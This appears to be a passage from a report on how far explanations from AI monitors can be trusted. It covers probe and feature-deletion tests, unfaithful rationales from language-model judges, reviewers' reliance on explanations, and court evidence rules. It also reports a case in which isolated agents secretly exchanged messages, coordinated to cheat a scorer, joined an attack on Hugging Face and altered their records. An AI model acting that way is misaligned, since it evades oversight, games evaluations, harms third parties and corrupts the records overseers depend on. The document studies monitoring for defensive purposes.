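A removal that doesn't change the model's behaviour is also hard to interpret. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a model that stores the same quantity *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*). If a probe reads the first copy, deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second. The deletion won't change the model's behaviour if the model uses the second copy, even though it depends on *y*, but will change it if the model uses the first, even though *y* is still available.

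In one small model, a probe was 98.7% accurate before its direction was deleted, and a refitted probe was 98.8% accurate afterwards. Jiang therefore kept fitting probes and deleting their directions until no linear probe beat chance, where that was possible, and compared the damage with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy after the full deletion, but less than 3% after the random deletions. An auditor who hears that a feature "made no difference when removed" should ask whether anyone refitted the probe.

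### Association, dependence and specificity

Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, distinguishes three levels of support for an explanation:

- **Association.** The feature is more active in violations than elsewhere.
- **Dependence.** Changing the feature changes the model's predictions.
- **Specific support.** The dependence is specific to the behaviour that the explanation is about, and it holds up under the comparison and assumptions that the analyst declared.

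The verifier can apply the same levels to her classifier by editing the recording of electrical current. Suppose brief quiet spells, which weight updates cause during training, are more common in recordings of training than in other recordings. That difference is an association. Her analyst then intervenes by filling in the quiet spells in the flagged recording, and the score falls from 0.91 to 0.60. Filling in equally long stretches elsewhere lowers it only to 0.88, so the classifier depends on the quiet spells.

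The analyst repeats the test on a recording of prefill that everyone accepts as innocent. Filling in its quiet spells lowers the score from 0.85 to 0.55, and the control lowers it to 0.83. Subtracting the control's drop leaves an effect of 0.28, the same as in the first recording. The classifier relies on quiet spells just as much when it scores innocent work, so the verifier can't cite them as evidence that this GPU was training.

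### A monitor of human workers

Angdembay applied these tests to detectors of insider threats, meaning employees who misuse their access, for example by copying confidential files before they leave. The data came from CERT, a simulated set of an organisation's activity logs with scripted incidents. The main detector was a language model, Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on daily written records of employees with no recorded misuse. Each day's score is the model's average error in predicting that day's record, so a high score means an unusual day.

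Part of the score reflected who the worker was. Alongside activity, each record contains profile fields, such as position in the organisation and simulated personality traits. Angdembay calculated a within-user AUROC, the chance that an insider's incident day scores higher than a normal day of the same person. It was 0.684 when the score included all the text. Leaving out the errors on the profile fields raised it to 0.851 and improved it for 58 of the 70 insiders.

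An auditor can learn little about this problem from an ordinary AUROC, because in 99.5% of the pairs of days it compares, the two days belong to different people. The model still used the profile fields even though they were left out of the score. When Angdembay paired a day's activity with another worker's profile, the model predicted that same activity less accurately.

The explanation to be tested was a set of five SAE features that were more active on incident days than on days from workers in a comparison group. Even this association was fragile. Among the insiders used to choose the features, one person accounted for 83% of one feature's activity. In a second simulated dataset, the five features were active on only 14 of 73 incident days, all from two people. Changing the comparison group also changed much of the list of features.

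Angdembay then removed the five features and measured the effect on 35 insiders whose data had not been used to rank the features. On incident days, the model's error in predicting activity rose by 4.41 thousandths of a nat per token (95% interval 1.81 to 7.28), so it gave the typical token a probability about 0.4% lower. Removing five other active features as a control produced almost none of this increase. The model therefore depended on the original five features, but only slightly.

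The dependence was not specific to incidents. Relative to the control, removing the features had a smaller effect on incident days than on matched normal days, by 4.60 thousandths of a nat (interval 0.62 to 9.43). Removing them also increased the error, and a larger error means a higher score, so an incident day looked more suspicious without the supposed reason for suspicion. This makes it awkward to explain a flag with these features.

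A patching test gave no better support. An earlier analysis, which used the best donor day, had suggested that feature values from innocent workers could "repair" the model's predictions for an insider's incident day. When the corrected test averaged over all suitable donor days, values from innocent workers made the predictions worse than values from other insiders' incidents did, relative to the control features. This result held under all four ways of matching workers.

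### How the choice of control can decide the result

The ideal control matches the removal in every respect except that it leaves the named features in place. Angdembay approximates this control with the edit nearest to the removal among those that preserve the features. "Nearest" depends on a metric, which is a rule for how much a change in each neuron counts. One standard metric counts every neuron equally, and another counts each change relative to the neuron's typical size. The two metrics select different controls, so they give different effects for the same removal.

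The tipping radius is the smallest change in the metric that should erase the effect, according to a linear approximation:

*r*\* = 2|*θ*| / (|*c*₁| + |*c*₂| + …)

The effect *θ* is the change in the model's error under the removal minus the change under the control. Each *cⱼ* is the rate at which *θ* changes with the logarithm of neuron *j*'s weight in the metric.

Suppose the effect is 3 and there are 100 neurons. For half of them *c* is +1, so raising the weight raises the effect, and for the other half it is −1. The tipping radius is 2 × 3 / 100, or 0.06. Lowering the first 50 weights by 3% and raising the other 50 by 3% reduces the effect by 100 × 0.03 = 3, to zero. Choosing at random which weights to raise and which to lower would typically change the effect by only 0.3, because most of the changes would cancel. An analyst who tried a few random metrics would conclude that the result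 was robust.

Angdembay ran this test 34 times on seven language models. In 33 of the runs, the tipping radius was at most 18% of the distance between the two standard metrics, and a change of that size removed at least 58% of the effect or reversed it. Random changes of the same size moved the effect by at most 11%, except in five runs with small or uncertain effects.

The evidence for monitors is much weaker than the total suggests. In 26 of the 34 runs, the model was a published language model not trained as a detector, reading web text, simulated CERT days or real security logs. Each run used both standard metrics, giving 52 measurements for these models, and the effect nearly vanished in 50 of them. For the trained detectors, Angdembay could show this in only two of 16 measurements, mainly because the effects were too small to measure precisely.

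An analyst is also unlikely to hit on the damaging metric by accident, because finding it requires adjusting thousands of weights with knowledge of the result. Switching from one standard metric to the other changed the size of the effect by 1% to 46% in the main runs, and by a factor of 2.4 in one rerun, but did not reverse the effect in any run. A careful analyst who picks a standard metric therefore runs a moderate risk. As with attribution methods, the greater danger is that one side tries many controls and reports the convenient one. Declaring the metric beforehand would largely prevent this. Angdembay recommends also reporting the tipping radius, but warns that it is a prediction, not a guarantee.

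### What carries over to monitors of AI systems

All of this comes from one preprint by a single author, and the audit of the main detector used simulated logs of people. That detector's closest counterpart is a language model that reads the logs of AI agents. Such a monitor could also give a particular agent or customer high scores regardless of what happened that day. An auditor can check for this by comparing each agent's flagged activity with its ordinary activity. The verifier can do the same with the flagged GPU. If the GPU's score rises above 0.80 whenever it serves customers, the flag reflects this operator's normal business.

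The size of the improvement from 0.684 to 0.851 depends on the profile fields in CERT's records, so it does not generalize. The tipping radius requires a neural network whose activations the auditor can edit, so it does not apply to a random forest like Rahman and Tajdari's, which has no activations.

Auditors can run experiments on AI systems that they cannot run on employees. A developer can often give an agent the same task again with and without the suspected cause, such as a particular instruction. This test intervenes on the agent itself, so it can provide evidence about why the agent acted, whereas editing the monitor cannot.

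### What an auditor should ask to see

If a monitor's team offers an internal feature as the reason for a flag, the auditor should ask for a record, made before anyone ran the intervention, that fixes:

- the features, the rule that selected them, and the examples or instructions behind their names;
- the comparison group, and how much of each feature's activity comes from a single agent or operator;
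- the control, including its metric, and the innocent cases on which the team will repeat the test.

The team should then report the results on violations and innocent cases side by side, with the tipping radius where it applies. It should also state whether the features were active in the flagged case, because the average effect does not show this. On 123 of the 1,362 incident days in Angdembay's main dataset, none of the five features was active, so they cannot explain a flag on any of those days.

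Some cases have no internal explanation because the team cannot build a valid control for them. For one detector, based on Llama 3.2 1B, Angdembay could build controls for only three of 600 cases. The auditor should ask how many cases the team left out and which companies' agents they came from, since the method might work for one company's agents and fail for another's. If the flagged case was left out, the flag may still be right, but the team should say that it has no internal explanation for this case instead of offering an explanation that it tested on other cases. The reviewer would then have to decide from the agent's logs and other records.

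## Written reasons from language-model monitors, and how human reviewers use explanations

An agent's logs can run to thousands of lines, and reading the rationale a language-model monitor writes for its flag is often the quickest way to understand them. A rationale can describe events accurately and still give the wrong reason for the flag, so reviewers need to check the description and the reason separately.

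Suppose the operator in the running case hands over the night's job records, and the verifier runs a language-model monitor over them. The monitor flags one job as probable training and rates it severe. Its rationale says that the job, declared as document summarisation, wrote a 14-gigabyte file every 90 seconds, as a training run does when it saves its weights. The verifier can check in a minute whether the job wrote those files. She would need an experiment to find out whether the files are why the monitor flagged the job, and she would learn more from it about the monitor than about the operator.

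### How the monitor writes its answer

A language model writes one token at a time. It computes the probability of each token from everything that comes before it, including the instructions, the records and its own answer so far. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested monitors with two prompts. The short one asks only for "true" or "false" on whether there was misbehaviour. The longer one also asks for a category, a severity (minor, moderate or severe), a brief description and exact quotations. Engineers who want a score instead of a verdict can take it from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

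*s* = P(true) / [P(true) + P(false)]

In the longer prompt's template, the verdict comes first and the quotations last. When the monitor flags a transcript, it therefore writes its reasons after the word "true", and the most probable continuation is a plausible case for misbehaviour. It would write such a case whether the verdict came from the quoted passage, the tone of the transcript or the name of a company. Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, which can affect the verdict, but it can also be an argument for a conclusion the model was going to reach anyway.

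A rationale is faithful if the factors it names are the ones that determined the verdict. Reading the rationale cannot establish this. The usual test is to change only a detail that should not matter, then check whether the verdict changes and, if it does, whether the rationale names that detail.

### Labels that change the verdict

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories, choose the better text in each pair and give a short reason. The researchers added a false label to each text, such as "written recently (in 2025)" or "written a long time ago (in 1950)", and then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it had the 2025 label and 42% of the time when it had the 1950 label. Both models explained their choices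 in terms of clarity, fluency and completeness, and neither mentioned a label in any of its reasons.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six models and six kinds of label. Swapping the date labels on stories moved Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned dates. Across all models and labels, the paper reports an average shift of about 18 points for answers and 23 for stories. The models' reasons mentioned the label about 10% of the time for answers and 2% for stories.

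Some models also cited a factor that had little measured effect on their choices. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% of its reasons for choosing between answers, and Gemma 3 27B in 25%. Yet swapping those labels changed their overall choice rates by only three percentage points and zero, respectively. An auditor who searched the rationales for signs of bias would have suspected these two models of ethnic bias and missed Claude 3 Haiku's preference for recent stories. Ethnicity may still have affected some of Gemma's choices, because the measure is a difference between overall rates, and changes in opposite directions cancel out.

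These models were choosing the better of two texts, not looking for misbehaviour. Most of them are now old, and the reasons they gave were brief. The results therefore don't show how often a current monitor's rationale is unfaithful, but the same test is easy to run on one. The verifier could replace the operator's name in the job records with the name of a company she trusts and run the monitor again. If the flag disappears, the name was part of the reason for it, regardless of what the rationale said about files. She would want to repeat the swap on many other records, since one changed verdict could be a borderline case.

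### What an omission proves

A rationale that leaves out one influence may still describe the others accurately. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint that researchers planted.

GPT-4o's choices give a rough idea of how often this could happen. If the date label only ever pushed the model towards the answer labelled as newer, the model would have chosen the first answer in 42% of pairs and the second in 28%, whatever the labels. The label would have decided the remaining 30%, where the model's reasons left out a decisive factor. In the other 70%, clarity and completeness may have been the real grounds.

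Mentioning a hint doesn't prove that the model used it, because a model may repeat a hint only to reject it. Researchers therefore have to judge whether a text says that the hint influenced the answer, and they often use another language model to do this. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* compared one such judge with human annotators and found that it agreed with them 80% of the time. But the annotators agreed with only 36% of its decisions that a text acknowledged the hint. A judge based on GPT-4o reached 87% overall agreement, and 80% of the texts it marked as acknowledging the hint were correct. A published rate of faithful explanations can thus depend heavily on which model judged the texts.

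### Collecting evidence before the verdict

If reasons written after a verdict tend to defend it, engineers could make the monitor collect its evidence first. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this with five small open models. In most of the experiments, the models compared two paraphrases of the same summary, so neither was better. The researchers first swapped the labels saying which paraphrase came from a language model and which came from older software. They then corrected the labels and asked again.

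When the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation, the models changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time. Telling them to work through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference (76% to 82%). In a third procedure, the models first wrote notes on each criterion, with exact quotations and no verdict. The software then locked the notes, and the models had to score the summaries from the notes alone. Under this procedure, they changed their verdicts 5% to 22% of the time.

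Part of the improvement could come from the models calling more ties. Without labels, they called a tie in 82% to 94% of cases under the third procedure and almost never under the first. They also called ties in 71% to 84% of cases when they worked through the criteria without locked notes, but they still changed most of their verdicts when the labels changed. Locking the notes therefore seems to have helped beyond any effect of calling more ties.

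Longer reasoning sometimes made the explanations worse. When Tapwal and colleagues padded one of the summaries with redundant text, the wording of the explanation favoured the padding in 30% to 55% of cases with the brief prompt, 48% to 70% when the models worked through the criteria, and 15% to 26% with locked notes. In this test, a rationale organised under four headings was more likely than a short one to present an irrelevant feature as a merit, even though it looks more careful.

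The study gives no confidence intervals and covers only summaries. Tapwal and colleagues also found that explanations changed greatly even when verdicts did not, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. That figure is hard to accept under their definition, because it would mean that two explanations of the same comparison were close to opposites. A monitor that ignores labels may still produce inaccurate explanations, and Tapwal and colleagues call resistance to irrelevant cues necessary but not sufficient for a reliable explanation.

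### Quotations that a reviewer can check

A reviewer can often use a monitor's rationale without knowing whether it faithfully describes how the monitor reached its verdict. If the rationale quotes a command that deleted a backup, the reviewer can look for that command in the log. The deletion is a reason to act even if the verdict came from something else. Software can search for the exact words to rule out invented quotations. The reviewer then reads the surrounding lines and decides whether the command broke a rule.

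Requiring quotations also changes the verdicts. Yang and colleagues built 1,505 pairs of responses and used them to test 22 models as monitors. Each pair had one misbehaving and one harmless response to the same task. The misbehaviour included breaking safety rules or permissions, following a misleading hint, and gaming a test instead of doing the task. They published detailed results for four of the monitors, and the likelihood ratios below come from those monitors' error rates.

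| Monitor | Missed cases, verdict only | Missed cases, with quotations | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with quotations | Likelihood ratio of a flag, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 25% | 32% | 50% | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% | 13% | 41% | 53% | 2.0 → 1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15% | 7% | 36% | 58% | 2.4 → 1.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% | 20% | 39% | 36% | 1.8 → 2.2 |

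All four monitors missed fewer cases when they had to quote evidence, but three of them raised more false alarms, and their flags became weaker evidence. If 1% of responses were misbehaviour, the share of Gemini's flags that were correct would fall from 2.3% to 1.6%. The absence of a flag would become stronger evidence, dividing the odds of misbehaviour by six instead of about four. Only Qwen3-14B improved on both counts.

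Yang and colleagues suggest that asking monitors for evidence makes them more likely to read too much into text that is easy to quote. On responses involving safety rules and permissions, Gemini's false alarms rose from 40% to 66%. Evidence that a model gave in to a hint is harder to quote, because the hint's influence may be spread over a long chain of reasoning. DeepSeek-V3 missed 37% of those cases with the longer prompt and 33% with the short one.

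The quotations may not have caused these changes, because the two prompts also differ in other ways. The longer prompt includes an instruction to look for "any misbehavior or misbehavior-driven features", which is a wider target than misbehaviour alone. It also includes an instruction to report nothing if the evidence is insufficient, but the false alarms still occurred. Some of them may be defensible. For part of the benchmark, the "harmless" response to a harmful request was just the one that human annotators had preferred, and it could still contain something objectionable.

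The extra false alarms might be acceptable if quotations let reviewers dismiss them quickly. Suppose a reviewer needs 20 minutes to read a transcript and two minutes to check a quotation. Out of 100 harmless transcripts, Gemini would flag 36 without quotations, and reading them would take 12 hours. It would flag 58 with quotations, and checking those would take about two hours. The reviewer saves this time only if they can recognise a false alarm from the quotation and a few lines around it. Yang and colleagues scored only the monitors' verdicts, not whether the monitors located the misbehaviour, so their results don't show whether reviewers could do this.

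### When the log is wrong

An exact quotation from a log can still mislead, because the log itself can be incomplete or false. For example, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat the automated scorer, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

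Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated at OpenAI's offices. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, parts of the record did not match what the agent had done. The agents had worked on altering their records because they mistakenly believed that the scorer would read them. All the alterations that METR saw were small. However, the 7% includes only the alterations that the investigators found, and their data lacked a small fraction of the relevant activity.

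A reviewer who finds a quoted command in a transcript therefore knows only that the transcript contains it. To check what the agent did, she needs a record that the agent could not write to, such as the logs of the machine that received the command. The investigators had few such records. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the investigators could not directly access the relevant infrastructure data or query the model involved. Without the model, they could not rerun an agent under changed conditions to see what had led it to join the attack.

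They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The evidence for this motive came from the agents' messages and chains of thought. Messages that hundreds of other agents acted on are better evidence of a plan than a reason a monitor writes afterwards for a reader, because the plan would have failed if the messages had misdescribed it. But the messages can still contain false beliefs, such as the one about the scorer.

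The investigation also gives a rough indication of the time and money needed to read the records. The team spent six days on site over three visits and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", and used roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI supplied free. That is about $300 per transcript, although some of the credits went to other analysis. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back for the third visit to give them a fuller set of transcripts.

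Even then, the records were easy to misread. The investigators first took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, for a stage of one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work. Checking quotations against the log would not have caught this mistake, because the word did appear in the log.

The verifier is better placed than they were because her coil gives her a record that the operator did not write. A training run usually pauses while it saves its weights. If the job records show a file every 90 seconds, she can look for breaks in the current at the same times. A match would support the records and the monitor's description of them. If the current shows no breaks, either the files came from something else or the records are wrong, and she should find out which before she accuses anyone.

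### What explanations did for fraud analysts

Most of the evidence on how working reviewers use explanations comes from outside AI oversight. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a deployed model had scored. Depending on the condition, the analysts saw only the purchase details, the details and the model's score, or both of these and an explanation of the score. The explanations came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a method for models built from decision trees.

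The analysts were most accurate, and slowest, when they saw neither a score nor an explanation. Adding the score made them faster but much less accurate. Adding an explanation to the score recovered only some of the lost accuracy. Comparing only the last two conditions would show that explanations help reviewers who will see the score anyway, but not that the analysts were more accurate with neither.

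Accuracy in that experiment may be a poor guide to how analysts perform on the job, because the researchers adjusted the sample so that half the purchases were fraudulent and counted every mistake equally. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They kept the actual fraud rate of 15% among the cases that analysts review, used 500 purchases in each condition, and let the analysts pass doubtful cases to a senior colleague.

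They also changed how they measured success. Their measure, percent dollar regret, is the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions lose:

regret = 1 − (realised revenue / possible revenue)

Suppose ten honest purchases are worth $100 each, so the possible revenue is $1,000. Blocking one of them loses $100, a regret of 10%, if the customer gives up and would never have come back. If letting a fraud through costs twice the purchase price, missing a $100 fraud gives a regret of 20%, and missing a $1,000 fraud gives 200%. All three mistakes count equally toward accuracy. The full measure also accounts for customers who pay another way and for the future business of those who leave.

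Two of the added conditions were controls, in which the analysts saw random or irrelevant explanations. If analysts do as well with a random list of features as with the one from SHAP, any benefit comes from simply having a list. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no evidence that any of the three real methods helped. They changed several things from the earlier study at once, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one change. The experiment was also small enough that it could easily have missed a modest benefit. With 500 cases and an accuracy of 70%, the margin of error is about four percentage points, before allowing for differences between the three analysts.

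The difference in fraud rates alone could have reversed a result. Suppose that, without explanations, reviewers confirm 60% of real frauds and wrongly confirm 20% of honest purchases, and that explanations make them more willing to agree with the model, raising these figures to 90% and 40%. If half the cases are fraud, accuracy rises from 70% to 75%. If 15% are fraud, it falls from 77% to 64.5%. Flags on AI systems are often right much less than 15% of the time, so an explanation that mainly makes reviewers more willing to agree would do even more harm there.

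### Agreement, confidence and accuracy

Over-reliance means accepting a recommendation that the reviewer could have recognised as wrong. The analysts became less accurate when they saw a score, which would fit this definition, and the score gave them little useful information. In the second experiment, the model automatically approved purchases that scored below 500 out of 1,000 and rejected those above 617, so the analysts mostly saw cases the model could not decide. Reviewers of monitor flags are in a similar position, because every case that reaches them has a high score.

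Explanations can increase this tendency. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which explanations led people to trust biased models. Other studies they cite found that people's confidence in their decisions did not track their performance. People who could predict a model's output from its explanation did not necessarily do better at a real task with the model's help. A company that asks its reviewers whether explanations are useful will therefore learn whether the reviewers like them, but not whether the explanations help them catch more violations.

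The choice of comparison can also make explanations seem responsible for gains that came from the model's predictions. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe an experiment in which five anaesthetists had to detect patients at risk of low blood oxygen. The anaesthetists made better decisions with a system that included SHAP explanations than they did unaided, but the experiment didn't test the predictions alone, which might have helped just as much.

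A company could try to protect reviewers from bad rationales by having a second language model check them. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) shows that the wording of the question put to that model makes a large difference. In the paper, language models explained why a request had been denied when there was more than one reason for the denial. An exact check then tested whether changing the facts named in the explanation would get the request allowed. Changing the facts behind one reason may not be enough, just as correcting one reading leaves the flag in place for the monitor that adds three features.

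When the researchers asked other models whether the reasons were correct, the models rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings barely separated explanations whose advice would work from those whose advice would fail, with an AUROC between 0.56 and 0.62. The models did far better when asked whether the named changes would get the request allowed, and one reached an AUROC of 0.97. This second question has a definite answer that the checking model can work out from the case, whereas almost any fluent explanation contains something correct. But the researchers knew which model was good at this only because they could compare its answers with the exact check.

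A checking model should therefore get questions such as "Does this command appear in the log, and did the agent have permission to run it?", and the monitor's team should test the model's answers on cases where they know the truth. None of the experiments with analysts provided this kind of evidence. They tested explanations of what moved a score, which did not point to anything an analyst could verify.

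The fraud analysts did well without a score, but that does not mean reviewers of AI agents should work without monitors. An analyst can read the details of a purchase in a few minutes, but nobody can read 1,300 long transcripts that way. Human auditors also did poorly in the study of sabotaged AI research described earlier, where their flags had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

The order in which the reviewer sees the monitor's output is easier to change. The monitor could first point her to a passage, and she could write down what she thinks happened before seeing the score or rationale. This would have roughly the same effect on a person as locking the notes had on Tapwal and colleagues' models, though those experiments didn't test it on people. A monitor's team could test it by giving some reviewers the passage first and others the complete rationale, using both staged violations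 and ordinary work. The cases should include about as many false alarms as reviewers meet in practice. Some rationales should be deliberately wrong, because only wrong rationales will show whether reviewers are checking what they read.

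## How courts, financial auditors and regulators treat evidence from opaque methods

A reviewer can confirm much of what a monitor reports by reading logs and other records. When the records are missing or the operator disputes them, the flag itself has to count as evidence. Courts, financial auditors and bank supervisors faced this problem before AI monitors existed, with fingerprint examiners, DNA software and credit models. They ask for different combinations of measured error rates, access for the other side, reasons, and corroboration.

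### Must anyone be able to explain the method?

One answer is that a good test record is enough to justify relying on an opaque method. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and that it is still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. They relied on evidence that the drugs worked. Plausible theories have often misled medicine, so requiring an explanation can favour a good story over an accurate method. On this view, the verifier should give the operator the monitor's error rates, and a chart of attributions adds nothing.

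However, a test record covers only the kinds of cases someone tested. An engineer who knew that Abbasi and colleagues' text detector relied on traces of one benchmark's templates could have predicted that it would fail on another benchmark. Doctors can also watch what happens to their patients, whereas a treaty verifier may never learn whether an operator was training. These are good reasons to want to understand a monitor, but the available explanations may not provide that understanding. In Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, SHAP did little better than chance on simple questions about a model. Testing the monitor on other hardware and other kinds of work may reveal more than these explanations do.

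A second answer is that the affected party is owed reasons, however accurate the method. Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases this on informed self-advocacy. People who live under an institution's decisions need to know its rules to plan, and how it reached a decision to contest it. An error rate gives them neither kind of information. An operator told only that the monitor wrongly flags 3% of innocent cases can't show that its own case is one of them.

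The operator can still contest the decision without an explanation of the score if the verifier has her own reasons for the decision, such as job records that the operator can dispute. Vredenburgh's argument is also about people, and a company or a state has a weaker moral claim to self-advocacy, although it needs the same information to defend itself. The argument therefore strongly supports explaining decisions, but it supports explaining scores only when a decision depends almost entirely on them.

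Rudin (2019) gives a third answer in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, which is to use models that people can read. An explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the user can't tell which those are. Rudin also argues that readable models are often just as accurate. On records from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that can draw on more than 100 pieces of information. She proposes that nobody should use an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate readable one exists.

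That condition matters for GPU monitors. On Rahman and Tajdari's data, logistic regression made more than five times as many errors as the random forest. This doesn't fairly test Rudin's claim, because nobody looked for the best readable model, and Gargiulo and Kulp's rule about quiet spells suggests that a good one may exist. But even a readable model can be misunderstood, as when someone can see that the monitor computes A minus B but misunderstands what B is for.

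Fleisher (2022) defends simplified explanations on philosophical grounds in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. Scientists learn a great deal from models they know to be false. For example, the ideal gas law treats molecules as points that don't attract one another, but it still explains why the pressure in a sealed container rises with heat. A simplified model of a monitor can likewise distort the details and still show the pattern that matters, so it isn't worthless just because it sometimes disagrees with the monitor.

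Fleisher's defence convincingly answers the claim that an unfaithful explanation can't explain anything. But chemists know that the gas law fails at high pressure and have measured by how much, while a reviewer with a LIME chart rarely knows where it fails. The defence is therefore more useful to an engineer who wants to know how a monitor generally behaves than to an overseer who has to justify one flag. The monitor's team could reduce this problem by measuring and reporting how closely the simplified model follows the real one on cases like the flagged one.

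### Valid in general, valid in this case

American federal courts judge expert evidence mostly by its reliability. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, whoever offers an expert witness must show that the testimony will probably help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and applies them reliably to the facts of the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court told judges to consider, among other things, whether anyone has tested the method and how often it errs.

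In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) connected the rule's last two requirements with two kinds of validity. According to its report, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*, a method has foundational validity if studies have shown that it gives repeatable, reproducible and accurate results, with measured error rates. It has validity as applied if the examiner could use it properly and did so in the case.

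PCAST was willing to accept a method that nobody could fully describe, but only if its error rates had been measured. For methods that depend on human judgement, it wanted "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose origin the researchers know and count the mistakes, without asking how the examiners reach their conclusions. Fingerprint comparison met this standard, but PCAST warned that its false-positive rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. At the second rate, a reported match would raise the odds that two prints came from the same person by a factor of only 18, even if the examiner never missed a true match.

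The distinction shows where the flag on the GPU is weak. Rahman and Tajdari's results on held-out runs are evidence that their classifier can recognise training among the kinds of work they tested. Their tests didn't include a GPU serving many customers at once, and the results don't show that the verifier's coil or software is reliable. The verifier would have to show that the method works on that sort of job and that she used it correctly on the night.

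### Machine evidence without an expert

Rule 702 covers expert testimony, but it doesn't clearly apply when a technician who knows nothing about the classifier prints its output and brings it to court. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) gives the example of facial recognition results presented by someone who merely "pressed the button". The committee, which Judge Furman chairs, drafted a new Rule 707 to apply Rule 702's four requirements to such evidence.

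The committee revised the draft in May 2026. Under the new version, a party offering AI output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, and a judge could accept other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The party would also have to notify the other side. According to the accompanying note, if nobody can explain a system, a judge should in most cases find that the party has not adequately proven the system's reliability. But the party can overcome this if an expert describes how the system was trained and shows, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs.

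Under the draft note, judges should also ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone validated the system in similar circumstances, whether anyone could reproduce or audit the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system. The verifier could easily let the operator's expert rescore the recording. Letting the expert run thousands of other recordings through the classifier would be more valuable, but it would also teach the operator how to evade the classifier.

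None of this is law. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the first draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. After receiving comments, the committee decided to consult technical experts instead of publishing the revised draft. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (May 2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that panelists at the October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. In November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project.

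Trial lawyers feared that the first draft, which covered all "machine-generated" evidence, would catch routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics expected that poorer litigants wouldn't be able to afford the experts. The Justice Department thought existing rules were adequate, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, but civil and criminal litigators warned that judges were already taking AI evidence at face value. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that a reliability hearing would probably force vendors to disclose error rates, training data and validation studies that they would rather keep private.

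The law professor Jeffrey Bellin has proposed another way to close the gap (abstract reproduced in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*). Witnesses generally can't testify about what another person told them, because that is hearsay, and Bellin would treat what an AI system told them the same way. Judges could then use the existing hearsay rules to help decide which AI evidence to admit. Furman's committee had doubted that hearsay law fits, because it usually relies on cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Bellin's proposal seems better suited to a language-model monitor's written rationale, which at least resembles testimony, than to a numerical score such as 0.91.

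Ontario may act sooner. Its Civil Rules Committee has sent the attorney general a proposal that would have parties disclose which AI system they used, how it was trained and what prompts they gave it, according to Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026). Judges would keep the discretion to assess reliability. Disclosing a language-model monitor's prompt would be useful because the prompt strongly affected error rates in Yang and colleagues' tests.

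### DNA software and its source code

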